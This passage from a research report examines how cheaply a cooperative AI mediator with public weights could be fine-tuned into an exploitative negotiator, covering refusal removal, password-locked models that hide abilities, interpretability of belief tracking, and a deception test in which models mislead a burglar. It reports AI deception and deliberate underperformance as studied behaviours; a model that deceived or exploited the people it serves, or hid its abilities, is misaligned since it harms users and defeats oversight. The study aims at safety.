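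The model's biology scores improved considerably. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. Most of the improvement across the biology tests came from removing refusals and letting the model browse the web, so the released model already had much of the ability.

The cybersecurity tests gave a different result. The original model never refused them, so there was no reluctance to remove. Training on 264 practice challenges raised its score on professional-level problems slightly, but within the margin of error. It solved none of the more realistic simulated attacks without hints. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too early. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that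 OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that neither kind of training had brought the model to the company's "High" level of dangerous capability. Current models are far more capable, so the scores are out of date, but the contrast between the two subjects is still informative.

If a redirected negotiator already knew how to exploit a seller but refused to, a small amount of fine-tuning might make it dangerous. If it was willing to bargain for one side but conceded too much, removing refusals would do little. GPT-4o, for example, persuaded people about equally well with and without its safeguards. Additional training did little for gpt-oss-120b, which already had extensive practice using tools and completing long tasks, but quickly improved Liu and colleagues' buyer. An attacker's gains may therefore depend heavily on how much bargaining practice the model has already had.

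These studies show that a developer shouldn't rely on refusals to protect the users of a mediator whose weights are public. But none of them started with a model that had learned to cooperate with particular people and then tested whether it could use its predictions about them against them, so they don't show that fine-tuning would turn the mediator's skill at finding agreements into skill at exploiting people.

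### Why a mediator can't be kept ignorant of people

If refusals are so easy to remove, a developer might prefer to filter whatever a hostile negotiator would need to know from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as particular facts about viruses, but doubt that it works for tendencies like producing toxic text. When other researchers filtered out toxic and harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate, possibly because a model needs to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

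Predicting people involves both knowledge and general understanding. Novels, news reports, emails and online arguments all show how people respond to offers, insults and broken promises, so a filter that removed all of this would leave very little text about people. A narrower filter might remove only manuals on manipulation or records of fraud, but a model could still learn that people make concessions when they are frightened, because ordinary stories show this too.

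Removing this knowledge would also make the mediator worse at its job. Suppose a landlord hints that a tenant will lose their home unless they accept a rent increase. A good mediator has to recognise the threat, predict that the tenant may agree out of fear and help them answer freely. A hostile negotiator could use the same prediction to decide when to make the threat. A developer can remove specialised biology facts that most users never need, but a mediator needs to understand pressure to protect people from it.

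Even a mediator that started out knowing little about its users would learn about them during the negotiation, because each party explains what it wants and reacts to proposals. This is much like giving a filtered biology model the passage it needs. Data for further training would also be easier to get than expert text on biological threats, since a few hundred human games were enough to improve Liao and colleagues' negotiator.

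Filtering is more promising for confidential facts about individuals. A developer could leave people's past price limits, debts and deadlines out of the training data and store them in a separate database with strict access controls. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that a hosted model could consult restricted databases of dual-use scientific knowledge only for trusted users. Someone who stole the mediator's weights would then get its general understanding of people but not the private details of those it had served. This would not help if the attacker could also open the database, or if the mediator's operator turned it against its users.

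## How the cost of conversion can be measured

No published study appears to have measured how much training it takes to turn a cooperative negotiator into an adversarial one. Liao and colleagues came closest, but they trained each negotiator separately from GPT-3.5 and never retrained a cooperative one for a selfish goal. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trains small models to bargain for their own side, but compares them with the untrained base model, not with a model that had learned to cooperate. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) covers the cooperative half of such an experiment. Its negotiator reached agreement about 92% of the time at the start of training and about 97% after 1,900 steps.

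Conversion cost is the data, compute or money needed to turn a cooperative system into an adversarial one of a stated strength. The figure means little without that strength, because removing a model's refusals can cost less than a dollar and still leave a poor bargainer.

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) studies the related problem of making a public model expensive to adapt to harmful tasks. It separates data costs from compute costs. An attacker with only a few records of hard bargaining lacks data, while one who can simulate endless practice games mostly has to pay for compute. The paper aims to make conversion so expensive that an attacker would rather start from scratch, so the cost of conversion is compared with the cost of starting from scratch.

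### How much data earlier training saves

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured what a model keeps from earlier training. They trained some language models only on Python code, and others on ordinary text before fine-tuning them on Python. They define effective data transferred as the additional Python that a model of the same size, trained only on Python, would have needed to match the fine-tuned one. For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the effective data transferred was about 1,000 times that amount.

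When fine-tuning data is scarce, a simple formula fits their results:

*D*ₜ = *k* × (*D*f)^α × *N*^β.

Here *D*ₜ is the effective data transferred, *D*f is the amount of fine-tuning data, *N* is the number of parameters, and *k*, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. For text to Python, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. Ten times as much fine-tuning data therefore raises *D*ₜ by only about 50%, while a model ten times as large raises it by a factor of about 2.4. Earlier training contributes most, relative to the fine-tuning data, when there is little fine-tuning data.

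The definition works for negotiation if data is counted in adversarial games instead of characters of Python. The constants don't carry over, because Hernandez and colleagues measured transfer only to Python and didn't test reinforcement learning. They also found that small models trained on plenty of Python did worse if they had first trained on text, an effect they call ossification. A mediator with ingrained generous habits might similarly need more games than a model that had never learned to mediate.

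*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) also estimates the most that any amount of earlier training could save, called the transfer gap. A developer could use the same approach to predict whether ten times as much cooperative practice would make a mediator much easier to convert or make little difference.

### An invented example

Suppose researchers want an adversarial negotiator that captures 70% (an invented figure) of the available gain from sellers it hasn't met before. They train three systems with the same selfish reward until each reaches this target.

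| Starting point | Games needed | Share of the blank-start cost | Effective data transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank network | 10,000 | 100% | 0 games |
| General model | 800 | 8% | 9,200 games |
| Cooperation-trained model | 500 | 5% | 9,500 games |

Training an adversarial model from scratch takes 10,000 games, compared with 800 to convert a general model that has had no cooperative training and 500 to convert the cooperative model. Converting the cooperative model therefore takes 5% as many games as starting from scratch, but this figure overstates the danger of cooperative training, because general training accounts for 9,200 of the 9,500 games saved. Cooperative training saves the other 300, which is 37.5% of the games it takes to convert the general model.

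The comparison with the general model is the one that matters for policy, because no sensible attacker would start from a blank network when they could download a general model. Henderson and colleagues similarly argue that if an equally capable model is open, malicious actors can use it instead of a restricted one. At $1 per game, withholding the mediator would cost the attacker an extra $300, not the $9,500 implied by comparison with a blank network. If the general model had also needed 500 games, converting the mediator would still cost 5% as much as starting from scratch, but withholding it would not raise the attacker's costs.

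Comparing conversion with training a blank network is even less informative for language models. A blank network would have to learn English before it could negotiate, so nearly any conversion would seem to take almost no effort by comparison. The comparison makes more sense in small games where agents choose from a list of moves.

Needing 300 fewer games could still be important if the attacker has to practise on real people. If each game has a 0.1% chance that someone reports the attacker, the chance of finishing without a report is about 45% over 800 games and 61% over 500.

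The choice of general model also depends on what the measurement is for. Researchers who want to learn what cooperative training adds should use the model the mediator was built from. A developer deciding whether to release the mediator should use the best model that attackers can already get. If the mediator was built from a private model much stronger than that one, releasing it would also give attackers the private model's strength, and they might save far more than 300 games.

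### The saving in terms of compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, offer another unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They used it to compare improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute *C*.
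2. Add the improvement and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same performance.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

An improvement has a gain of 5 if the unimproved model would need five times the training compute to perform as well. Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

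For a mediator, the "improvement" would be its cooperative training, and the performance would be its adversarial score after a fixed amount of conversion. Suppose, after 500 games of conversion, a general model trained with 1.5 times the compute scores as well as the mediator. The gain is 1.5, and an attacker without the mediator could get the same result by waiting for a slightly larger open model. A gain of 20 would be a much stronger reason to keep the mediator private.

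Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers and don't have high confidence in any single estimate. The gain also varies with the task. Instruction training gave GPT-3 a gain above 3,900 on following instructions and none on many other language tests. Researchers therefore can't infer the gain in adversarial bargaining from how much cooperative training improved mediation.

### How few examples recover a hidden ability

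If a conversion takes little training, the model might have learned a new skill quickly or already had the skill. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues studied the second case in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by deliberately hiding abilities. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the hidden abilities by fine-tuning the models without the password.

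On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while a multiple-choice knowledge test required a few hundred examples. Examples from one subject also tended to restore performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. If bargaining works the same way, a few records of ruthless car sales might also make a mediator bargain ruthlessly over rent.

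Recovery was less reliable when the team could only score the model's own answers and reinforce the better ones. This worked for code if the weak answers were good enough to begin with, but it worked less well for mathematics because the model rarely produced a good solution to reinforce. In a toy task, models trained to hide the ability from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models trained to hide it later. A mediator that learned cooperation early might also be harder to convert, though these models followed a simple password rule and a mediator's restraint may be more complicated.

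*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) has since used models with hidden abilities to compare recovery techniques. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures the budget in trained parameters instead of examples. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the difference in performance between a model before and after full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

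*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure in bits. A model predicts the answer to each training example before learning from it. For each example, the researchers record how many bits of surprise the true answer carries and subtract the finished model's average surprise on new examples, then add up the differences. If four successive answers carry 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits and the finished model averages 2, the excess description length is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0, or 4 bits. The companion paper, *Bits That Count*, reports that bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level.

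To apply the measure to a mediator, researchers could train it on records of skilled adversarial bargainers, with each of their offers as the answer to predict. A small total alongside a large improvement would suggest that the mediator already knew how to bargain that way. Donoway and colleagues warn that learning the format of an answer can look like learning the skill, so researchers should score only the terms of each offer, not its wording. The result also depends on the training algorithm, which must be the same for every model compared. Because the measure needs correct answers to predict, it suits imitation better than reinforcement learning.

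### A sound experiment

An experiment on conversion cost should begin with copies of one base model that differ only in their training history.

| Training before conversion | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| None in negotiation | Shows what an attacker could do without the mediator |
| Practice at making valid offers, with no reward for good deals | Separates knowing the rules from knowing how to cooperate |
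| Cooperative negotiation (λ = 1) | Provides the mediator to convert |
| Self-interested negotiation (λ = 0) from the start | Shows how good the adversary could have been with the same total training |

The second row matters because most of Liao and colleagues' gains came from models learning to complete the game. Without it, the researchers could attribute to cooperation a saving that any practice would have produced. They would then train every copy with the same selfish reward and repeat each run several times.

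If the planner has a separate model of its counterpart, researchers should convert the planner in three ways: with the old counterpart model frozen, with the old one free to keep learning, and with a new one trained only on the adversarial games. Suppose the scores after 500 games are 60, 75 and 50. The old model's predictions helped, since 60 beats 50, but they were wrong about some of the new situations, since further learning raised the score to 75. Morri and colleagues ran a partly similar test. In one of their simple games, their switching agent reached the best joint result with its policies frozen and came close to it while still learning. But they froze the whole agent, so their test can't isolate the effect of the counterpart model. Most language models have no separate part to freeze, so researchers would have to ask the model to predict the other party's next reply and compare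 its accuracy before and after conversion.

The tests need counterparts that were absent from every model's training, including people who can adapt. The same people should return for several sessions and be paid for each point they score, and the researchers should tell a random half of them that the agent is bargaining for itself. If the agent's advantage disappears by the third session or among those who were warned, the conversion is worth much less to an attacker who deals with the same people repeatedly.

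Willingness and skill need separate scores. Suppose two converted models both average 40 points, but one makes a serious attempt in only half its games and averages 80 in those, while the other always tries. A little more fine-tuning might double the first model's score, but the second needs to learn how to bargain. Counting only the serious attempts could overstate skill if the model tries mainly in easy games. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to bring out an ability: prompting a "helpful-only" model, which developers haven't trained to refuse, and fine-tuning on the task. It would help to use both, first removing refusals from every copy and measuring its skill, then measuring how much bargaining practice improves it.

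Evaluators should plot the results against the training budget, starting with a prompt and no training. O'Neill and colleagues improved their agents' win rate with one to three sentences of prompting, so some of the conversion may need no training. Evaluators could then measure the score after 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 games, and give the compute and money spent at each point. Testing at only one budget can mislead, because scores can fall with further training. In one of Liao and colleagues' experiments, a self-interested negotiator averaged 4.7, 5.8 and then 3.6 points against people over three successive rounds of training.

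The curves may also cross. The cooperative model could lead at 300 games because it can already find deals, but fall behind by 3,000 because of ossification. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) describes research in which fine-tuning improved a model slowly at first and then much faster, so an experiment that stops early might miss most of the gain. Extending a curve beyond the data is also risky. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that simple curves closely match progress in reinforcement learning, but only over a limited range of compute.

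These experiments would not be very expensive with small models. Testing four training histories with three treatments of the counterpart model, five times each, would take 60 conversion runs. A run like those that trained the grocery traders costs less than $600, so the total would be less than $36,000, plus the cost of the earlier training. Tests with people cost much less. Liao and colleagues collected 1,175 games from at most 60 workers, who earned $37.50 on average, for a total of at most about $2,250.

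### Results that would mislead

A weak target makes every conversion look easy. If the adversary only has to reach valid agreements, a mediator may meet the target before any retraining. The cooperative negotiator in *Learning to Negotiate* probably would, since its agreement rate is about 97%. A better target would be the average score of experienced human bargainers against the same counterparts.

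The target should also reward the adversary's own gain. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows that an agent rewarded only for lowering another's payoff may sabotage the game, even against its own interests. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) gives the example of a partner that stands still in a corner. A negotiator could similarly refuse every deal, which takes no skill and no model of the other parties.

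Another problem is testing an agent against the same simulated seller it trained with. The agent may have learned that seller's quirks, such as conceding whenever the buyer sounds angry, and be no better against anyone else. Simulated sellers can also be too trusting. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained models sometimes invented market prices to support their offers, because the game gave them no real ones. A simulated seller that believes such claims would make the conversion look easier than a person who checks them would.

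Self-play also distorts the measurement because both sides develop the same habits. After cooperative training, 89.6% of games between copies of Liao and colleagues' model ended in a deal where neither side could gain without the other losing. With people, the figure was 38.0%, partly because fewer games ended in agreement. The strictly competitive version improved only against itself. A researcher who measured the cost of conversion only in self-play could therefore record a success after a few hundred games for a negotiator that can't reach a deal with an unfamiliar partner.

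Errors can also lead researchers to overestimate the cost of conversion. For example, reinforcement learning may fail where a few demonstrations would have been enough. Researchers should therefore try several methods, as an attacker would, and report the lowest cost at which one works. They should also report the cost of failed attempts, since an attacker might have to make similar ones.

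## Interpretability studies of whether beliefs are represented separately from goals

Measuring how much training an attacker needs to convert the mediator doesn't reveal which parts of it the attacker reused. A language model has no labelled parts for its predictions about people or for its goals, but training might still have separated the two. If a model represents a seller's beliefs in the same way whether it is helping or exploiting the seller, it could use those representations immediately when given a new goal. If those representations are mixed with the model's own goals, changing the goals might also damage its predictions.

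Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, have mostly worked on the more basic question of whether language models represent other people's beliefs at all, as distinct from the facts.

### Reading out a belief and changing it

The usual test is a false-belief story. In one example, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't, so she still believes the pitcher contains oat milk. A model that tracks only the facts will get her belief wrong in the second version. A negotiator also needs to track beliefs separately from facts, for example to recognise that a buyer hasn't heard that a rival withdrew an offer.

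Researchers look for such beliefs with probes. As a network processes a story, each of its parts produces a list of numbers *x*, called activations. A typical probe computes

probability that the statement is true for Noor = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*),

where σ converts any number into a probability. Researchers fit *w* and *b* on labelled stories, then test the probe on new ones. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a form that a simple classifier can read. It doesn't show that the network uses the information.

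Researchers test this by shifting the model's activations in a chosen direction, or replacing them with activations from a different story, and checking whether the answer changes as expected. A random change of the same size should have little effect.

### Separate signals for the belief and the fact

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used both methods. They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct stories like Noor's, each followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." They then trained probes on the model's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was actually true. For whether the character believed it, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

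The team then pushed the most informative heads towards "the character believes this, but it is false" while the model answered questions about characters' beliefs. They repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. The last column of the table shows how often a model got both versions of a story right.

| Model and intervention | Character knows the truth | Character is mistaken | Both right |
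|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek, belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Mistral became much better at telling the two versions apart. DeepSeek mostly seems to have become more likely to answer that the character was mistaken, since its score on both versions hardly changed. An intervention can therefore change a model's answers about beliefs without improving its ability to track who knows what.

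Zhu and colleagues also applied the direction they had found with belief questions while the models predicted what characters would do next. For characters with mistaken beliefs, Mistral's accuracy rose from 30% to 40%, and DeepSeek's from 48% to 57%. This is encouraging evidence of a shared representation, because a planner needs to use a counterpart's beliefs to predict what the counterpart will do.

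Models that process video may share fewer representations between tasks. *Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on questions about a person's goals, beliefs and next actions. The representations involved were consistent within each kind of question but differed from one kind to another, so the team calculated separate corrections for each. An attacker who found how a model represents beliefs might still have to find how it represents intentions.

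The basic distinction between belief and fact does appear in video models. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced GridToM, a dataset in which two characters move between rooms and a closed door blocks their view. Probes on some attention heads could distinguish a character's perspective from that of an observer who had seen everything. The probes' labels combined choosing the right perspective with drawing the right conclusion from it, so the probes' accuracy doesn't measure how well the models represent belief alone.

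### Model size and small changes in wording

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, compared 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Probes could usually decode the facts from the first layers, but could decode a character's belief only from the middle layers onwards. They decoded beliefs more accurately in larger models, and fine-tuning models to follow instructions or chat also improved accuracy, especially for smaller models. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that larger models answered belief questions better only after training on a lot of text, so size alone may not be enough.

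Bortoletto and colleagues then changed the prompts without changing the stories' meaning. They added ten random tokens, or a second belief statement taken from an unrelated story. They also tried two changes that should have helped, specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story and stating what the character had believed at the start. In *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of this work, they report that the representations were sensitive even to such helpful changes.

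All 12 models are old, and newer ones may be more robust. But this fragility complicates any comparison between cooperation and competition. A prompt that tells a model to exploit someone changes many more than ten tokens, so a probe could fail for reasons unrelated to the new goal.

### How a model keeps track of who believes what

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out much of the mechanism in larger models. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob pours beer, then Carla pours coffee, and the model must say what Carla believes her container holds.

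The model marks each character, container and drink as first or second. At the word for each drink, it stores a record of which character and container the drink belongs to. When the question arrives, the model uses the character and container to find the matching record, which identifies the answer as the second drink. It then goes back to the second drink to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. If the story mentions that one character can see the other, a further lookback adds what the observed character did.

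One experiment separates the last two steps, working out which drink to retrieve and retrieving it. The researchers took a second story in which the correct answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned, and copied activations from its final position into the original story. If the model had already retrieved the word, the answer should become "tea". If it had only worked out which drink to retrieve, the copied activations should point to the first drink in the original story, "beer", which is the wrong answer for both stories. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, copying activations at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", while copying them after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 test cases.

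Such a mechanism should be useful for almost any goal. A mediator correcting Carla and a fraudster choosing a lie she might accept both first have to retrieve what she believes. However, Prakash and colleagues asked only neutral questions about stories that the model already understood.

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) examined how a model keeps a belief separate from the truth. They used short texts, such as one in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. They found that one part of the model stores the colour, and a "router" at the end of the question selects whether the model answers with the colour Anna believes or the real one.

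Editing the stored colour affected answers about reality nearly as much as answers about belief. Editing the router made the model switch between Anna's colour and the real one in every test case. The models also used these routers in ordinary operation. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 95.6% to 0%, and removing the reality router cut its accuracy on questions about reality from 100% to 2.2%. The same arrangement appeared in versions of Qwen and Mistral.

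The study also illustrates why reading information out of a model's activity isn't enough to show what controls its answer. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe on a colour word could distinguish perfectly whether the word described Anna's belief or reality, but the part of the activity there that controlled the answer didn't distinguish between them. A researcher using only a probe would probably have looked for the switch in the wrong place.

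If negotiating models work this way, deleting their memory of other people's false beliefs would also damage their memory of facts, because both use the same store. Removing the belief router would be more precise, but a mediator without one couldn't recognise a misunderstanding.

### When a probe may only be reading the words

A probe can succeed simply because its labels are predictable from the input words. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Earlier researchers had taken success at this task as evidence that models could inspect themselves. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input words as encoded before the network's first layer, and these often predicted the labels as well as the models did, or better.

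In one test of claims about introspection, Singh and colleagues used labels that described whether a fact Gemma 3-27B knew or a false claim in the prompt had more influence inside the model. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", got 57% of one set of labels right, compared with 48% for the model itself. Their warning that a label about a mental state may still be predictable from the wording also applies to belief probes.

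In Noor's story, she believes the statement about oat milk if she doesn't see the swap and the one about almond milk if she does. A simple probe on the separate words should fail because the answer depends on both which milk is named and whether she saw the swap. But a network could combine these two clues without representing Noor as someone with beliefs. Bortoletto and colleagues found that probes trained on randomly shuffled labels performed no better than chance, which shows that their probes weren't just memorising examples but doesn't rule out this kind of shortcut. Steele and colleagues guarded against other shortcuts, such as repeating the last colour mentioned, by including two colours and varying their order.

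This problem may explain why studies disagree about which layers of a model represent other people's mental states. In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) had one copy of a model read a negotiation, then inserted its activations into a second copy and asked the second copy what each negotiator believed, wanted and intended. Activations from early layers gave the most accurate answers. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the second copy identified the first negotiator's desires with 41% accuracy from layer 2 but only 2% from layer 24. Li, Shi and Deng conclude that early layers hold most of the information about mental states, whereas Zhu and colleagues and Bortoletto and colleagues found characters' beliefs in the middle layers.

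Early activations still contain most of the original wording, so the second copy may have worked out the answer itself from the text of the negotiation. Activations from the first layer gave 37%, close to the unmodified model's 40%. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the early layers had already inferred what the negotiators wanted.

### Representing a belief without acting on it

*CoSToM* also describes a negotiation in which a model correctly infers that its partner wants firewood but then offers water. It makes a suitable offer when the prompt tells it to consider the partner's mental state. Similarly, knowing the other side's priorities did little to improve results for the buyers and sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' car sales.

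*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this weakness in a simpler setting. The model gpt-oss-20b moved through a grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The team used probes to estimate where the model represented itself as being, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the value the model loses by not choosing the move that is best under these estimates.

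Suppose a probe gives an 80% chance that the agent is in a place where moving left is worth 5 and moving right is worth 1, and a 20% chance that it is in a place where left is worth 0 and right is worth 4. Moving left is then worth 4.0 on average and moving right 1.6, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 2.4 between the value of its move and the value of the better one.

Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probes' estimates of the model's position became less precise after reasoning, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from a clearer representation of the grid. These gaps are rough because the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four moves.

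More direct evidence comes from three cases Okcu and colleagues describe, in which the model correctly stated that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. They also found that text influenced the model's choices far more than edits to its activations did. When they added a sentence to its reasoning claiming that its second-choice move was correct, it switched to that move in every case where it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70%. Even when that probability was at least 95%, it switched in 62.5% of cases. Pushing its activations towards a target move worked only 3.6% of the time, the same as a random push. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of its reasoning worked in at most 20.8% of cases.

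The negative results apply only to the edits that the team tried, and the grid contained no other party. They still suggest that editing activations is an unreliable way to redirect a planner. An attacker who can change the prompt or the model's written reasoning would probably do better that way. The same gap between what a model knows and what it uses could also protect people from a redirected model, which might know what a seller fears and fail to act on it. But attackers can narrow this gap too. Li, Shi and Deng trained the early layers of their models to support correct answers about mental states, and report better negotiation and persuasion as a result.

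### A test of goal independence

None of these experiments changes what the model is trying to achieve for the person whose beliefs it represents. Goal independence can be stated as a claim with two parts, both of which an experiment could show to be false:

1. A probe trained on a model's activations while it cooperates with someone also reads that person's beliefs correctly while the model competes with them.
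2. The same edit to the represented belief changes both the cooperative and the competitive behaviour, each in the way that its goal predicts.

Suppose a buyer's only rival bidder has withdrawn, but the buyer still thinks the rival is interested. A mediator and a hostile seller's agent would use this false belief differently.

| Belief the model represents | Mediator | Hostile seller's agent |
|---|---|---|
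| Buyer thinks the rival is still interested | Tells the buyer that the rival has withdrawn | Stays silent and holds out for a high price |
| Buyer knows the rival has withdrawn | Moves straight on to the price | Accepts that the threat is gone and lowers the price |

Researchers would give both versions of the model a text that matches the first row. They would then edit the represented belief to match the second row and check whether each version's behaviour changes to match. The edit must not change the model's knowledge of the facts, because if the model came to represent the rival as still interested, the mediator would also have nothing to correct. Researchers should choose the edit's location and strength using only the cooperative version, because adjusting the edit separately for each goal would defeat the purpose of the test.

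If the probe fails under the new goal, the belief may still be intact. Suppose a probe labels a belief true whenever its score is above 0, and in cooperative conversations true beliefs score 1.5 and false ones −1.5. If a hostile prompt lowers every score by 2, they become −0.5 and −3.5. The probe now labels every belief false, so it is right only half the time on a balanced set, although the two kinds of belief are still 3 points apart. Moving the threshold to −2 would restore its accuracy. Researchers should therefore also report the probe's accuracy after adjusting the threshold, and the accuracy of a new probe trained on competitive conversations. Low accuracy for the new probe would be much better evidence that the information was gone.

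A probe's success could also be misleading, because if the conversation states what the buyer believes, a probe that detects only the words will work under any goal. The buyer's belief should therefore depend on what the buyer saw or heard, and a classifier given only the raw text should do worse than the probe. The edit also needs to work on the cooperative version first. Okcu and colleagues' edits achieved little, so an edit might change neither the cooperative nor the adversarial behaviour, and we could then learn nothing about the goals from the result.

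No published study appears to have run both parts of this test. Zhu and colleagues come close, because a direction they found using questions about beliefs also changed predictions of actions. But their models always had the same goal, to answer correctly, and predicted a character's actions without choosing actions of their own. Steele and colleagues showed that a single store is used to answer questions about both belief and reality, and that a router trained on the word "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced". They changed what the question asked and how it was worded, but not the model's goal regarding Anna.

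Researchers could build the test from existing materials. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' negotiation game, for example, they could train a probe to read the labour union's preferences from a compromising agent, then check whether it can also read them from a saboteur that had chosen the union as its victim. To cover redirection by fine-tuning, they would also have to fine-tune a cooperative model to pursue profit and test the same probe on it.

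If one language model passed the test, planners trained only on cooperative value could still fail it, because they may lack the distinctions that a hostile goal requires.

### Training a model to treat others more like itself

Carauleanu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, take almost the opposite approach. They try to reduce deception by making a model represent itself and other people more similarly. They give the model pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they refer to the model or to someone else, and fine-tune it to reduce the difference between the activations:

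overlap loss = average of (activations for self − activations for other)².

The idea is that deceiving someone requires the model to distinguish its own beliefs and goals from theirs. In the main test, a burglar can enter only one of two rooms and asks the model which to choose. One room contains a cheap object, and the other contains an expensive one that the model has the goal of keeping. Recommending the cheap room counts as deception.

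After training, the share of deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% in Mistral-7B-Instruct, from 100% to 9.3% in Gemma-2-27b-it, and from 100% to 2.7% in CalmeRys-78B. The team reports little or no loss of general ability.

These large effects have at least two possible explanations. The training may have changed the model's motives so that it gives more weight to what Bob wants, which would move the objective weight λ towards 1 and leave the counterpart model intact. Alternatively, the training may have stopped the model from distinguishing Bob's knowledge from its own. The model may then treat Bob as already knowing where the expensive object is, and therefore have no reason to lie. Both changes lead the model to recommend the expensive room, so the burglar's question can't distinguish them.

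If the training changed only the mediator's motives, the mediator would still recognise Noor's mistake about the milk and could correct her. That would be good evidence that beliefs and goals are at least partly separable. But an attacker would still have an accurate model of other people, and a little fine-tuning might restore the old motives, as it often undoes other safety training. If the training had made the represented beliefs less accurate, both the attacker and honest users would get a worse model of people.

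False-belief stories could help separate these explanations if they require the model to keep track of its own knowledge as well as someone else's. For example, the model could learn privately that Bob's key is in a drawer while Bob thinks it is in his coat. Researchers would ask where Bob will look, and then where the model would advise him to look. If only the model's motives had changed, it should answer "coat" and then "drawer". If it confused Bob's knowledge with its own, it would probably answer "drawer" both times. Probes and edits like those of Steele and colleagues could then check whether the trained model still had a working router for other people's beliefs, or had just stopped using it when it spoke to Bob.

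## A case study of Diplomacy agents that ally with and attack the same players

Meta designed Cicero, an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, to keep its predictions of other players separate from the score it pursues. In a language model, researchers have to use probes and edits to look for separate beliefs and goals. Cicero also has to cooperate with people it may later attack, so it shows how one model of a person can be used for both cooperation and attack.

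In Diplomacy, seven players command the great powers of Europe in 1901 and compete for 34 territories called supply centres. Whoever controls 18 wins, although the survivors can also agree to a draw. Each turn, players talk privately in pairs, then write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. Every unit has the same strength, so an attack on a defended territory needs support from another unit, which can belong to a different player. Players therefore need allies to make much progress. But agreements are not binding, and an ally who has moved their armies away from a shared border is easy to attack.

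### How Cicero predicts, plans and talks

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, started with records of 125,261 games that people played online, 40,408 of which included messages. They trained a network to predict each player's orders from the board and the player's conversations. However, imitation models play worse than the people they copy in chess, Go and Diplomacy (*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2022).

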